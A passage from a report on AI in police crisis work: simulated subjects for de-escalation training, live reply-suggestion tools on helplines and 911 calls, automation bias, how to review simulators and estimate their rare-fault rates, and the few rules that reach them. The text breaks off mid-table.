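Better evidence of transfer comes from training for detectives who interview children about suspected abuse. These detectives need to ask open questions, such as "Tell me what happened", because a leading question like "He pushed you, didn't he?" can prompt a child to repeat the interviewer's suggestion. Kask, Pompedda and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children*, trained Estonian police on simulated children and then examined transcripts of their real interviews.

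The simulated child's replies were videos selected by software, not output from a language model. A human operator listened to each question and classified it, and the software then chose a reply using probabilities from experiments on how real children answer that type of question. After each interview, the detective heard what had "happened" to the child and discussed four of the questions he or she had asked.

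After the training with feedback, the share of recommended questions in real interviews rose from 48 to 59 per cent. Detectives asked roughly as many good questions as before but fewer bad ones, and suggestive questions fell from 6.2 to 1.8 per interview. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to showing that police who practise on a simulated person behave better with a real one.

The study covered only 17 detectives and about a dozen real interviews after the training. The team planned to compare randomised groups in the field, but too few detectives took part and several dropped out, so it instead compared interviews from before and after the training. The detectives also chose which transcripts to submit, and they may have picked their best once they knew what the researchers were looking for.

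Feedback again improved performance within the simulation. Detectives who practised without it did not improve until they received it. *AI avatar tells you what happened* cites a pooled analysis of 394 people and 2,208 simulated interviews in which feedback reliably improved questioning. Improvement may also take several sessions. *Extended reality (XR) in psychosocial and forensic interventions* describes a randomised trial with Japanese students in which the benefit appeared only from the fourth interview.

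There are two reasons to expect less from a de-escalation simulator than from simulated interviews with children. First, open questions are better than leading ones in almost any interview with a child, so a detective can learn to ask them and use that skill in nearly every case, but what an officer should say in a crisis depends much more on what the person has just said. Second, the simulated children's reactions were based on experiments, while a language model's reactions to an officer are not.

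### How officers could learn the wrong lesson

An officer learns from a simulated subject by noticing what works. Any regular fault in the subject is therefore a possible lesson, but researchers have observed only some of the steps from fault to habit:

| Possible lesson | What could teach it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy makes no difference | A subject that ignores it | Observed in novice counsellors, with no unpractised group for comparison |
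| Answer quickly | A subject that replies at once | Novice counsellors reported feeling rushed; whether the habit lasts is unknown |
| People calm down within a few exchanges | A subject that is too cooperative | Inferred; researchers have documented the fault but not its effect on officers |
| People in crisis attack | A subject that turns hostile without cause | Inferred |
| The right phrase will work on anyone | A phrase list that sets the mood or score | Inferred |
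| Silence means the system is loading | A subject that takes several seconds to reply | Inferred |

Expecting quick compliance may be the most dangerous of these, because it would feel like competence. Suppose an officer has practised 30 times with a simulated subject who sits down by the fifth exchange. When a real man is still shouting at the fifteenth, the officer may conclude that talking has failed and reach for his arm, even though the man may only have needed more time.

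Expecting an attack would instead make the officer more guarded. An officer could learn both lessons from one product if its characters either gave in or turned violent. A trial that counted only total force might miss both habits, because their effects could partly cancel out if officers were too trusting in some calls and too guarded in others.

Learning phrases can help beginners, who need something to say. In the counselling trial, trainees who saw more examples of strong empathy showed more of it afterwards. The danger is that trainees will recite phrases instead of listening. One trainee worried about turning into a "generic text counselor", and a man in crisis would probably soon notice if a police officer sounded equally generic.

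The counselling trial offers some evidence of the effect of timing. In the opening chat, 45 per cent of trainees felt at least moderately rushed, and several blamed the patient's instant replies. One forgot that the patient had said his therapy was court-ordered, and asked him again. The share who felt rushed fell to 30 per cent by the last chat, so people seem to adapt.

An officer who trains on a slow system might get used to four-second gaps and become more patient, which would be welcome, or might stop treating a person's silence as meaningful. Hasan and colleagues' best small model replied in 0.38 seconds on local hardware, compared with 3.50 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash over the internet, though speech conversion would add time to both.

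### The case for simulators

Human role-play is not a safe default either, and nobody has shown that it is the part of a training course that reduces force. A colleague who plays the subject knows the day's lesson and may calm down as soon as the officer tries the technique being taught. He may also go easy on a friend or play the scene for laughs. Even the careful scenes in the CIT trial lasted five minutes at most, so human role-play can also teach officers to expect a quick resolution.

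The most obvious advantage of software is that officers can practise more often. If 1,000 officers each practised for ten minutes a month, their sessions would total 2,000 hours a year. Staffing every session with a role-player and an instructor would take 4,000 hours, or roughly two full-time posts. Scheduling those sessions is probably harder than paying for them, whereas an officer with a headset can practise whenever a shift is quiet. Because the effects of a course seem to fade quickly, ten minutes every month may well be more useful than another full day every few years.

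Software saves less time if practice needs good feedback, as the trials with counsellors and detectives suggest it does. Having a person review every session uses up much of that time, while an automated judge makes errors of its own. A reasonable compromise would be for software to comment on every session and for an instructor to review one in every few with the officer.

Software can also vary a scene more than a small team of role-players can. The same man might be frightened one day, drunk the next and hiding a knife on the third, and the officer would have to find out which. If a conversation goes wrong at the eighth exchange, the software can return to the seventh and let the officer try something else. An actor can also go back, but won't reproduce the first seven exchanges exactly.

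Practising in private may help people learn from mistakes. Some officers are unwilling to ask a colleague "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" in front of a class, but they need to practise saying it aloud before they ask a stranger. One trainee in the counselling trial thought a stubborn simulated patient was a good way to ease beginners into difficult conversations. Others found it discouraging, and one who was criticised on six of seven replies felt that no reply would ever be good enough. A simulator therefore has to limit how many corrections it gives.

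The early results are also respectable for so little practice. With feedback, trainees' questions and reflections improved by 0.36 and 0.32 standard deviations. Louie and colleagues compare these improvements with gains of 0.29 to 0.49 in an earlier study of role-play under human supervision. The two studies measured skill differently, but the comparison is some reason to think a well-designed simulator could do part of an instructor's job.

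### What a decisive trial would measure

A trial could settle much of this by giving every officer the same classroom course and then randomly assigning squads to one of four groups: no practice, monthly practice with a human role-player and feedback, monthly practice with a simulated subject but no feedback, and monthly practice with a simulated subject and feedback. Comparing the no-practice squads with the others would show whether practice adds anything to the course. Comparing the two groups that get feedback would show whether software is an adequate substitute for a human role-player. Assigning whole squads, as Tempe did, means officers from different groups work fewer calls together.

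Before going back on duty, officers should practice with human actors in scenes designed to reveal wrong lessons learned in the simulator. One actor could stay agitated for 20 minutes however well the officer spoke. Another could agree to everything to end the conversation, and a third could play someone who hears voices but poses no danger. Officers trained on an unrealistic subject are likely to do worse in at least one of these scenes, even if they excelled in the simulator.

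The raters would need a good scale, and *A trans-disciplinary approach to assessing police responses to mental heath crisis* notes that there are few. It introduces DePICT, the 42-point scale from the study of ten officers. DePICT covers 14 skills, such as giving people space, listening and explaining decisions. In that study, a researcher who had helped develop the scale did the scoring. A larger trial should use raters who have no stake in the scale or the simulator and don't know how each officer practised.

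Body-camera footage of randomly chosen calls, including the many that end without force, would probably be the most useful measure of conduct on duty. Reviewers could code how long officers let someone talk, how often they repeat commands and whether they ask about suicide when they should. Telephone interviews would add the public's view. Official reports of de-escalation would be much less useful because the recorded rate can already be too high to show much improvement. In Oklahoma City, for example, supervisors recorded some form of de-escalation in nearly 90 per cent of the incidents in which officers used force.

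The trial should also count uses of force and injuries, including injuries to officers, but it would have to be large. By the formula used for Tempe, detecting a 20 per cent fall between two groups takes about 640 incidents, and detecting a 10 per cent fall takes about 2,800. Tempe recorded 658 incidents in the six months before its training, so a department of that size would need more than two years to detect the smaller fall. It would need even longer if the trial had four groups or if incidents were concentrated among a few officers, and several departments would then have to take part.

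A department that can't run a trial on this scale can still learn from how it introduces the headsets. Engel and Cherkauskas point out that agencies can rarely train everyone at once, so they can randomise which officers train first and compare them with those still waiting. This costs little, but the department has to plan it before the headsets arrive, because there is no comparison group once everyone has one.

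## Language models that suggest words during a real crisis

Software could bypass the problem of transfer by suggesting words to an officer or call-taker during the encounter. Most documented tools for emergency services only handle routine calls, or transcribe, translate and summarise emergency calls for staff. The clearest example of a model drafting people's replies in a live crisis comes from a text helpline in India.

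### What services use in late 2026

According to a survey of 740 emergency communications staff, 42 per cent of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). That figure includes both centres that rely on AI every day and centres that are only considering it.

On non-emergency lines, the software speaks to the caller. Hoodline's *Fort Worth Enhances Emergency Communications with New AI System* (2025) describes one such system announced by Fort Worth, where police are also testing the Arlington trainer. It takes calls in English or Spanish about matters such as fireworks and abandoned vehicles. Staff monitor the calls and can step in if one becomes an emergency. In Lake County, Indiana, an agent named AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

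Colorado Springs police launched an AI agent for non-emergency calls in September (Smith, 2026, *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*). Boulder police chose one from Axon (*Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026), and Salt Lake County's was due to launch on 4 December (KSL, *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*). New Orleans uses AI on 911 calls, but only to screen some duplicate crash reports when no call-taker is free (TechSpot, *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers*). AI limited to non-emergency lines can still receive crisis calls, because a suicidal person may ring the non-emergency number to avoid making a fuss.

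Most tools used on emergency calls give information to the call-taker. Motorola Solutions' *Dispatcher Assist Suite* transcribes, translates and summarises calls. Police1 reports that Axon's Prepared software highlights addresses and words such as "gunshot" as the caller speaks. RapidSOS shares call summaries and transcripts between agencies and has run field trials with several police departments, including Miami's (Payne, 2026, in *RapidSOS Real-Time Public Safety Interoperability*). Jannene reports that operators in Milwaukee do not use their coaching software, CommsCoach, during calls, but that the department is looking at real-time tools.

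Translation is harder to classify because a call-taker or officer decides what to say, but the model chooses every word the other person hears. An officer who speaks no Spanish can't tell whether the model has turned a polite request into an order. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) describes two-way translation as a use of AI in emergency centres, and Axon announced live translation for officers' body cameras in 2025.

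| Tool | What the software does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency phone agents | Speaks to the caller | Deployed |
| Transcripts, keyword alerts and summaries | Informs the call-taker | On sale, with some in use |
| Live translation | Speaks or writes for both sides | On sale to 911 centres; announced for body cameras |
| Indian helpline copilot | Drafts the counsellor's reply | Deployed since March 2025 |
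| Dutch helpline tool | Shows the counsellor similar past chats | Tested in a randomised trial |

### Seven seconds behind the caller

Suppose Mark, the man with the pills, is on the phone with a call-taker whose software suggests a reply each time he speaks. She asks him what is on the table.

1. Mark mumbles, "Pills. Dad's gun." The speech recogniser writes "Pills. Dad's gone."
2. Four seconds later, a suggestion appears: "I'm sorry about your dad. Do you want to tell me about him?"
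3. The call-taker reads the 13 words at about four words a second, which takes just over three seconds. While she is reading, Mark adds, "She doesn't know it's here."
4. About seven seconds after Mark mentioned the gun, the call-taker offers her condolences.

At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, Mark could have said another 18 words in that time. The suggestion is kind and fits the transcript, so nothing on the screen looks wrong. But Mark has just told someone about a gun and heard her change the subject. He may decide she isn't listening.

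If the call-taker heard "gun" clearly, she will ignore the suggestion. The danger is greater if she only half heard it because she was typing a note about the pills, since the transcript could then lead her to the wrong conclusion. AT&T (2026), which sells technology to emergency centres, says call-takers listen, type, assess, prioritise and coordinate all at once. The error also means that no keyword alert for "gun" will appear, and a summary for the officers on their way to Mark's house will omit the weapon.

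In a simulator, an instructor could stop the exercise, play back the audio and let the trainee try again. A later review of Mark's call may find the error, but it can't change what he heard or what the officers didn't know. The call-taker's best check is to ask, "Did you say there's a gun?" The question is worth asking on any such call, but she has less reason to ask it when the transcript shows no uncertainty.

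Police negotiators have long used a human version of this arrangement, in which a second negotiator listens and passes notes to the one talking. These notes also arrive late, but the person writing them hears the subject's voice and can hold back a note that no longer fits. Software could do some of this by removing a suggestion as soon as the caller speaks again, but it might then rarely show one during a fast exchange.

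### What suggested wording has achieved

The best-known trial in favour of suggested wording is *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which recruited 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online support platform. Each wrote replies to ten existing posts from people seeking help. Some volunteers, chosen at random, could also ask a model called HAILEY for sentences to add to their replies or use in place of their own.

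On a scale from 0 to 6, an automated scorer rated the empathy of replies written with HAILEY at 1.77, which was 19.6 per cent higher than the 1.48 for replies written without it. Human raters preferred the assisted replies 47 per cent of the time and the unassisted ones 37 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. Volunteers who found it hard to write supportive replies gained most, scoring 39 per cent higher than similar volunteers without help.

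This is good evidence that suggestions can help untrained people express empathy in writing. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. In its experiment with 968 people, participants said they felt empathy but often failed to put it into words. However, the TalkLife trial excluded posts about suicide and self-harm, and nobody was waiting for an answer. It also measured the empathy in the replies, not whether the people who had asked for help felt better.

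*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied a copilot that more than 200 counsellors could use in real crisis conversations on an Indian WhatsApp helpline. A counsellor asks for a draft reply, then edits, sends or discards it. Of the 56 counsellors who answered a survey, 98 per cent found the copilot helpful and 79 per cent felt less stressed when using it. Some said it had picked up details they had missed, such as a client's absent husband.

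The counsellors' edits complicate the case for adding empathy. Of the 27,778 drafts they substantially changed, they removed expressions of empathy from 33.5 per cent, added them to only 7.5 per cent, and removed questions from 55 per cent. A model's drafts can evidently contain more sympathy and more questions than a trained counsellor wants to send. One counsellor also complained that the model moved to coping techniques "way too soon", which would be a serious fault with a man who first needs to talk about his job.

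Counsellors disagreed most about the highest-risk conversations. Nearly 20 per cent of those surveyed said the copilot helped most in cases of suicide and self-injury, while 14 per cent said it helped least in those cases. One counsellor reported being able to write a better reply in the time it took the copilot to produce one. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work at the helpline that found better counselling quality with the copilot, but their own study did not measure client outcomes.

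The Dutch suicide-prevention service 113 ran a randomised trial of a recommender tool during live chats. *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, by Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, describes how the tool finds the five most similar moments in past chats that help-seekers had rated positively, and shows what the counsellor in each chat wrote next. The tool generates no text itself. Its designers disabled copying and pasting so that counsellors would put the idea in their own words.

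The 27 counsellors with the tool rated their ability to handle difficult situations at 7.54 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for the 21 without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The team had planned for 74 participants, so the trial could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. It also measured counsellors' confidence rather than the effect on people seeking help.

The most revealing problem was that counsellors often asked the tool for suggestions too early or too late. Of the 180 requests that the researchers could classify, only 64 came at a suitable moment. Many of the others came after the counsellor had already replied, or while the help-seeker was still writing. At suitable moments, the tool offered something useful 83 per cent of the time. Counsellors in this trial took about 45 seconds to reply, with or without the tool, and on the phone Mark would probably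 hang up long before that.

Suggested words may also lose their effect if the person suspects they came from an AI. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) cites a study in which AI-assisted replies seemed more empathic than human ones until people learned that AI was involved. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, studied 75,777 conversations that counsellors on the Indian helpline held without AI assistance. Clients suspected AI in 1.5 per cent of these conversations, and 21.5 per cent of those clients said they wanted a human.

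Most counsellors reassured suspicious clients with messages such as "I assure you; this is not ai!", and more than half of those clients became less suspicious. A counsellor who has just sent a model's draft can't honestly give that reassurance.

### Accepting wrong advice under time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and again two weeks later with AI advice. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

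The advice improved the experts' overall performance. But at a rate of about 7 per cent, experts who had been right on their own gave a wrong answer after seeing bad advice. Time pressure made these errors larger, because experts relied more heavily on the software when they had less time, but it didn't make them more common.

One common measure of such reliance is the weight of advice:

$$\omega = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

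Here $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final answer. If a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 per cent and settles on 50 per cent, the weight is 0.5. In a separate statistical model from the experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence was greater under time pressure.

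Estimating cells in a still image is very different from talking to Mark, and Rosbach and colleagues note that other studies of time pressure have produced mixed results. But the experiment was easier than a live call in one way, because the pathologists had already judged every image by themselves and so had an $I$. A call-taker who reads a suggestion before thinking of a reply has no answer of her own to compare it with.

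The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. On a live call, reading out the line on the screen takes almost no effort, while rejecting it means thinking of a better one while Mark waits.

Experience made the pathologists less reliant on the software, but beginners may not always be the most trusting. On the Indian helpline, only 45 per cent of counsellors with under six months' experience agreed that the copilot helped keep clients safe, compared with 86 per cent of those with more than three years, though the groups were small. The study also can't show how often counsellors sent bad drafts, because it counts rejected drafts together with those sent almost unchanged.

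### What services, vendors and critics want

Emergency staff mostly favour a cautious start. Carey's respondents wanted AI used first for routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human workers. APCO International, an association for emergency communications staff, advertised a webinar on guiding call-takers during live calls without adding screens or steps. According to its description, transcripts often fall short during those calls.

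Vendors emphasise speed; Motorola, for example, promises "faster, safer responses" while staff "maintain critical oversight". That oversight only helps if the call-taker has the time and attention to notice an error, as the call with Mark shows.

Pham and colleagues suggest giving counsellors a single empathic phrase or a safety warning, for example, instead of a complete draft. This could also suit phone calls better, because a warning such as "Ask about weapons" takes a second to read and leaves the call-taker to choose the words. Most of the Dutch helpline staff whom the developer asked would rather see a real past conversation than more tailored advice of unknown origin, according to CWI's *How AI can improve 113 Suicide Prevention's counselling services*.

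Critics have also objected to secrecy. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public (EMS1, *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure*, 2026). EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the department had not addressed a 2019 memo warning of bias related to accents, disabilities and race. Experts want the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

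The American Civil Liberties Union argues that an AI-drafted police report can alter an officer's own memory of an event. The same could happen to a call-taker who reads "gone" a few seconds after hearing "gun".

### Who answers for a harmful suggestion

On the Indian helpline, the counsellor controls every message and is responsible for it. This rule is clear, but it is harsh on a call-taker who has three seconds to judge a suggestion her employer told her to use.

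American law gives an injured caller limited options. Many states protect 911 centres and their staff from claims of ordinary negligence, though often not gross negligence. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require the state to protect people from harm it did not cause. But courts judge an officer's use of force by what a reasonable officer would have done at the scene, and software's involvement in the conversation does not by itself excuse the officer.

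The vendor's liability is less settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but the teenager had used that chatbot directly. A company whose software only suggests words could argue that the call-taker made the final decision about what to say.

A new lawsuit may test what happens when no human approves a chatbot's words. *Allegheny County, PA, Firefighter Found Dead* (Nicol, 2026) reports that a firefighter's family alleges an AI chatbot answered the national suicide hotline. They allege that after he described how he would kill himself, it asked about his pain level and a survey. *Lawsuit accuses 988 Lifeline, care providers of systemic failures* (WPXI, 2026), which may cover the same case, reports a wife's allegation that nobody arranged a welfare check or followed up after her husband stopped responding.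 No court has ruled on these allegations.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls as high-risk, and it requires people who understand the risk of automation bias to oversee them. A tool that ranks calls by urgency would fall under these rules, but one that only suggests a reassuring sentence might not.

In any of these disputes, investigators would need to know what the call-taker saw and when. A centre should keep the audio, the transcript, each suggestion and the time it appeared. If the centre kept only the audio of Mark's call, the call-taker would appear to have ignored the gun.

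## What human review must check and what it can miss

A call-taker has only seconds to judge a suggested line, but training leaves time for people to check the software's output. They can approve a fixed script, test a simulated subject before release, watch a session live, or review the logs afterwards, and each check catches different faults.

### From approving a script to reading the logs

A fixed script is the easiest material to review because somebody can read all of it. If a chatbot writes lines for an officer visiting Mark, a man sitting at a kitchen table with pills, a reviewer can read them in ten minutes and correct any order the officer has no authority to give. Every class then gets the corrected text. Omissions are harder to notice because every sentence in the script can be correct even if the officer never asks Mark about suicide.

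Reviewers cannot read everything a simulated subject might say. They can approve its persona, but the persona only makes some replies more likely than others. If an officer could say five meaningfully different things at each turn, ten exchanges would allow $5^{10}$ conversations, or nearly 9.8 million. At ten minutes each, they would take about 186 years of continuous listening. Many would be almost identical, so reviewing a sample can still be informative.

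Testers need ordinary sessions with ordinary officers to measure how often faults occur, and targeted sessions to find out how bad the faults can get. In a targeted session, a tester might insult Mark, say nothing for a minute or ask about a knife he never mentioned. Officers don't normally behave like that, so a developer can't use targeted sessions to calculate a fault rate.

An instructor who watches a session can stop it when Mark invents a revolver. Kehoe of MILO told Police Magazine that one advantage of AI replies is that the instructor can concentrate on the trainee, but then nobody may be judging the character's replies. A replay gives the instructor a second chance to catch errors. Halldale's *Why Police Are Turning to Virtual Reality* describes trainers at a 2025 Axon event who could follow officers' decisions live and play them back.

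Of the four, only logs let a reviewer see patterns across many real sessions, such as a subject who always calms down at the fifth exchange. They should include the audio, so that a reviewer can hear the officer say the "not" that is missing from the transcript. They should also include the persona, any retrieved passages and the model version, or nobody will be able to work out why Mark behaved as he did. By the time anyone reviews a log, the officer has already had the bad session, so somebody has to tell them what went wrong.

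| Review | What people see | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a script | Every word | Unlawful orders, breaches of policy | Omissions, and how a line sounds aloud |
| Testing before release | A sample of conversations | Frequent faults | Rare faults, and officers unlike the testers |
| Watching a session | One conversation, live | Invented weapons, rage without cause | Plausible inventions, and sameness across sessions |
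| Checking logs | Many past conversations | Patterns, and errors in transcripts | Anything the software did not record |

### What 30 sessions can show about rare faults

Axon seems to have published a more detailed account of testing its characters than any other police simulator vendor. It analysed 1,564 replies from 30 full training sessions and called them "highly valid, consistent, and appropriate". It did not report how many replies were faulty, what the scoring criteria were, or who or what rated them. Its test for racial bias, which changed only a label in the prompt, is also hard to assess.

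The number of sessions still limits what such a test could prove. As an illustration, which is not Axon's result, suppose that reviewers had found no serious fault in any of the 30 sessions. If a share $p$ of all sessions contains a serious fault, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

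$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 sessions, $p_{\max}$ is 9.5 per cent, so nearly one session in ten could go seriously wrong even if none of the 30 had a fault. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, a tester would need 299 sessions without a fault, or 473 sessions in total if one had a fault.

Putting 1,564 into the formula instead of 30 gives a maximum fault rate of 0.19 per cent per reply. An officer hears about 52 replies in a session, so at that rate about 9.5 per cent of sessions would still contain a fault.

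Even the figure of 0.19 per cent is too optimistic, because it assumes that replies are independent. Replies within a session share a persona, an officer and everything the character has already said. Once Mark has invented a revolver, he may mention it in a dozen later replies, while in another session it never comes up. Statisticians often adjust for this with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

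where $m$ is the number of replies per session and $\rho$ measures how alike the replies in one session are, from 0 (no more than any others) to 1 (all faulty or all sound). With $\rho = 0.1$, which is a guess, 1,564 replies are worth about 256 independent ones. With $\rho = 1$ they are worth 30.

The sessions may also resemble each other. Axon took them from agencies that had opted into one of its customer programmes, and it doesn't say how many agencies, officers or scenarios were involved. Officers at agencies that volunteer to share data may be more patient with the software than most. If so, the sample would contain few conversations with a rude or sarcastic officer, where a character's reaction matters a great deal.

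Whether a 1 per cent fault rate is acceptable depends on the fault and on how much officers practise. If 1,000 officers each had one session a month, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 120 faulty sessions a year, and 9.5 per cent would mean 1,140. A department could tolerate 120 sessions in which Mark invents a daughter, but it should be much more concerned about 120 in which he charges at an officer who has done everything right.

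### How experts built nine crisis scenes

The scenes for the randomised trial of CIT offer a good model for reviewing a simulated subject, because their authors had to make different scenes equally hard. Watson and colleagues worked roughly as follows:

1. They chose common types of crisis call, using ride-alongs with police, interviews, data on calls and scenarios from existing CIT courses.
2. For each type of crisis, they listed the skills an officer might use, and wrote the scene so that the officer would have a chance to show them.
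3. Police advisers explained what officers look for on arrival and which behaviours are likely to make them use force.
4. A psychiatrist and two psychologists, one of them a forensic specialist, described how a person with each condition might experience the moment and react to police.
5. Theatre consultants turned this into instructions for actors, including the limits within which they could improvise.
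6. The content experts and several outside police advisers read near-final drafts and judged whether the three versions of each scene were realistic and equally difficult.

The last step led to changes that a general reader would probably never have suggested. The team moved one mania scene so that all three were on public property, and reworded one psychosis scene so that all three were clearly on private property. The setting affects whether the officer could arrest the person for trespass. A language model could undo these changes by inventing a line such as "My uncle owns this place."

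Watson and colleagues developed the rating scale alongside the scenes, and discussed with the experts what each scene should prompt an officer to do. Developers of simulated subjects could do the same. If Mark's scene is meant to test whether officers ask about suicide, the reviewers should decide in advance what he must say to prompt the question, and check how often he says it.

A model follows directions less reliably than a trained actor does, so a developer would need one more step. After the experts approve the persona and its limits, they should read a batch of conversations and judge whether the character stayed within those limits. For the psychosis scene, they should check that the man never approaches the officer or raises the pipe, however the officer behaves.

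Expert approval makes a scene believable, but it doesn't establish that officers who do well in it will do well on duty. Watson and colleagues leave that question to future research. They cite studies of hospital doctors whose performance in simulations matched their performance with patients, but warn that police culture may make it harder for officers to use new skills.

This sort of collaboration can continue outside a research project. The Pennsylvania State Police have brought together clinicians, senior officers and trained role-players in their academy training since 2022, according to *Considerations for implementing simulation-based instructional training for police cadets* (2025). More than 400 cadets have been through the training.

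### Who should review, and what each person notices

Imagine that a chatbot has written this line for the officer: "You have to come with us, Mark. Hand me the pills and you're not in trouble." The simulated Mark answers, "OK. I'm fine now." Four reviewers would probably object to different things:

- **A police instructor** would see that the officer has to come within Mark's reach to take the pills, and that nobody has asked what else is in the room.
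- **A clinician** would ask whether Mark has already swallowed any. The clinician would also distrust such a quick recovery in a man who wanted to die ten minutes ago.
- **A lawyer** would question "have to", since the officer may have no power to take Mark anywhere. "You're not in trouble" is also a promise the officer may be unable to keep.
- **Someone who has met the police during a crisis of their own** might hear "not in trouble" as a hint that he could be. They might also recognise "I'm fine now" as what people say to make officers leave.

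None of the four would necessarily know that the software had misheard the officer or lost track of an earlier fact. The group therefore also needs someone who can read the system's logs and, preferably, doesn't work for the vendor.

Reviewers don't all have to read everything. The lawyer is most useful for fixed scripts and for the officer's lines in automated feedback, because officers learn from these what to say. Clinicians and people with lived experience should spend more of their time on recorded conversations, where they can judge how the simulated character, Mark, changes from one exchange to the next. Instructors need to see both, and are likely to be the only reviewers present during a session.

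### When a changed model needs testing again

A test result applies to one version of the whole system. Changing the language model can change the character completely, even if the persona stays the same. In the study of simulated patients with eating disorders, the choice of model mattered far more than the form of the case description. A new or newly fine-tuned model should therefore go through the full test again, including the targeted sessions.

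Smaller changes need only narrower tests. After replacing the speech recogniser, a developer can replay old recordings of officers and compare the new transcripts with what they said. Testers should check any new persona and any facts introduced by new retrieval passages. If a change affects what raises or lowers the emotional score, they should rerun the patient and dismissive scripts to see whether the subject still responds differently to them.

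Developers will adjust a system until it passes the test scripts they know about. Reviewers can guard against this by keeping some scripts private and replacing them from time to time.

A department may not know when its training software has changed. The Arlington prototype uses Google's language model and speech recognition, so Google can alter or retire either one. Axon published its test in May 2025, several months before the app's release, and promised "continuous rigorous testing" without giving a schedule. A buyer could ask for the version number of every component, notice before any component changes, and the option to keep the old version until reviewers have tested the new one.

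### Cost, habit and disagreement

Careful review takes a lot of time. Hasan and colleagues report that checking 100 videos for DeEscalWild, more than 30 hours of footage, took much longer than playing them. For a simulator, playing back 299 ten-minute sessions takes about 50 hours, or 100 hours of staff time if two people review each one. A company that sells to hundreds of departments can do that much review for every major update, but a department with 20 officers can't.

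Small departments already struggle to assess ordinary courses. A Police Magazine article on course certification quotes the complaint that most agencies "just don't know how to evaluate training" or lack the resources. The article says agencies can share the cost through IADLEST, an association of officials who set police training standards. IADLEST sends lesson plans, presentations and instructors' credentials to experts, who judge them on 70 to 80 criteria. The COPS Office, the US Justice Department's policing office, now offers a free review too, according to its *Law Enforcement De-Escalation Training Act (LEDTA)*. Several experts assess each course before the office decides whether to certify it.

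Shared review is the best answer to the objection about cost, but both of these schemes examine only a package of course materials. An expert could read every page and still not know what a simulated subject says in its 200th session. A shared review of simulators would have to include recorded conversations, and the vendor should publish the number of faults along with the verdict.

Reviewers may also approve material out of habit. After 200 acceptable conversations, it takes effort to review the next one carefully. Direct evidence from police training is lacking, but the experiments with AI-suggested labels and with pathologists show that people, including experts, accept some of a machine's errors.

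A substitute version of the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), dated 26 February, addresses police reports drafted by AI. It lists software settings that require a minimum amount of human editing or insert obvious errors into a draft. The bill would have made agencies publish which of these settings they required, left unused or let employees switch off, but it would not have made agencies use them.

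Requiring reviewers to make a minimum amount of edits works poorly for simulators, because a reviewer can meet the requirement by changing a few commas. Planting errors is more promising because it tests whether the reviewer is paying attention. Suppose a developer hides faults in 20 of the recorded sessions and the reviewer finds 15, a catch rate of 75 per cent. If the reviewer also finds six genuine faults, the estimated total is $6/0.75 = 8$, so about two remain undetected.

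That estimate is accurate only if the planted faults are as hard to notice as the real ones. Catching an obvious error shows only that the reviewer is paying attention. To test whether the reviewer would notice an invented revolver, the developer has to plant something equally plausible. The catch rate also affects the sample size. A reviewer who misses a quarter of faulty sessions would need 398 apparently clean ones, instead of 299, to show that fewer than 1 per cent of sessions are faulty.

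Even attentive experts may disagree. The two annotators for DeEscalWild always agreed on whether a video showed a genuine encounter between police and a civilian. They agreed 90.9 per cent of the time on how intense the encounter was and on whether to keep the video, though the sample size behind that figure is in doubt.

Much of the 90.9 per cent agreement could also be due to chance. The videos had already passed a filter, so both annotators probably voted to keep most of them. Two people who each kept nine videos in ten at random would agree 82 per cent of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). High agreement on rare faults can arise the same way, because two reviewers who almost never report a fault will almost always agree.

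Reviewers can reduce disagreement by separating facts from judgements. They can check whether the character Mark mentioned a weapon that isn't on his character sheet, but whether he calmed down too soon is a matter of opinion, and an instructor and a clinician may have good reasons to differ. Such disagreements are worth recording, since real officers and clinicians will also disagree about the same man. Somebody still has to decide whether to release the character, and it seems sensible to let any reviewer with a safety concern delay the release until the group has discussed it.

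### Which rules reach a training simulator

Few rules in force in late 2026 cover simulated subjects, and most rules that mention police use of generative AI concern written reports. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026) reported in June that the United States has no consistent national framework and that at least two states, California and Utah, regulate AI in police report writing.

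| Rule | Status | Reach over training simulators |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department training standards | Version 1, released August 2026, in a pilot phase | Yes, when a simulator is part of a course seeking certification |
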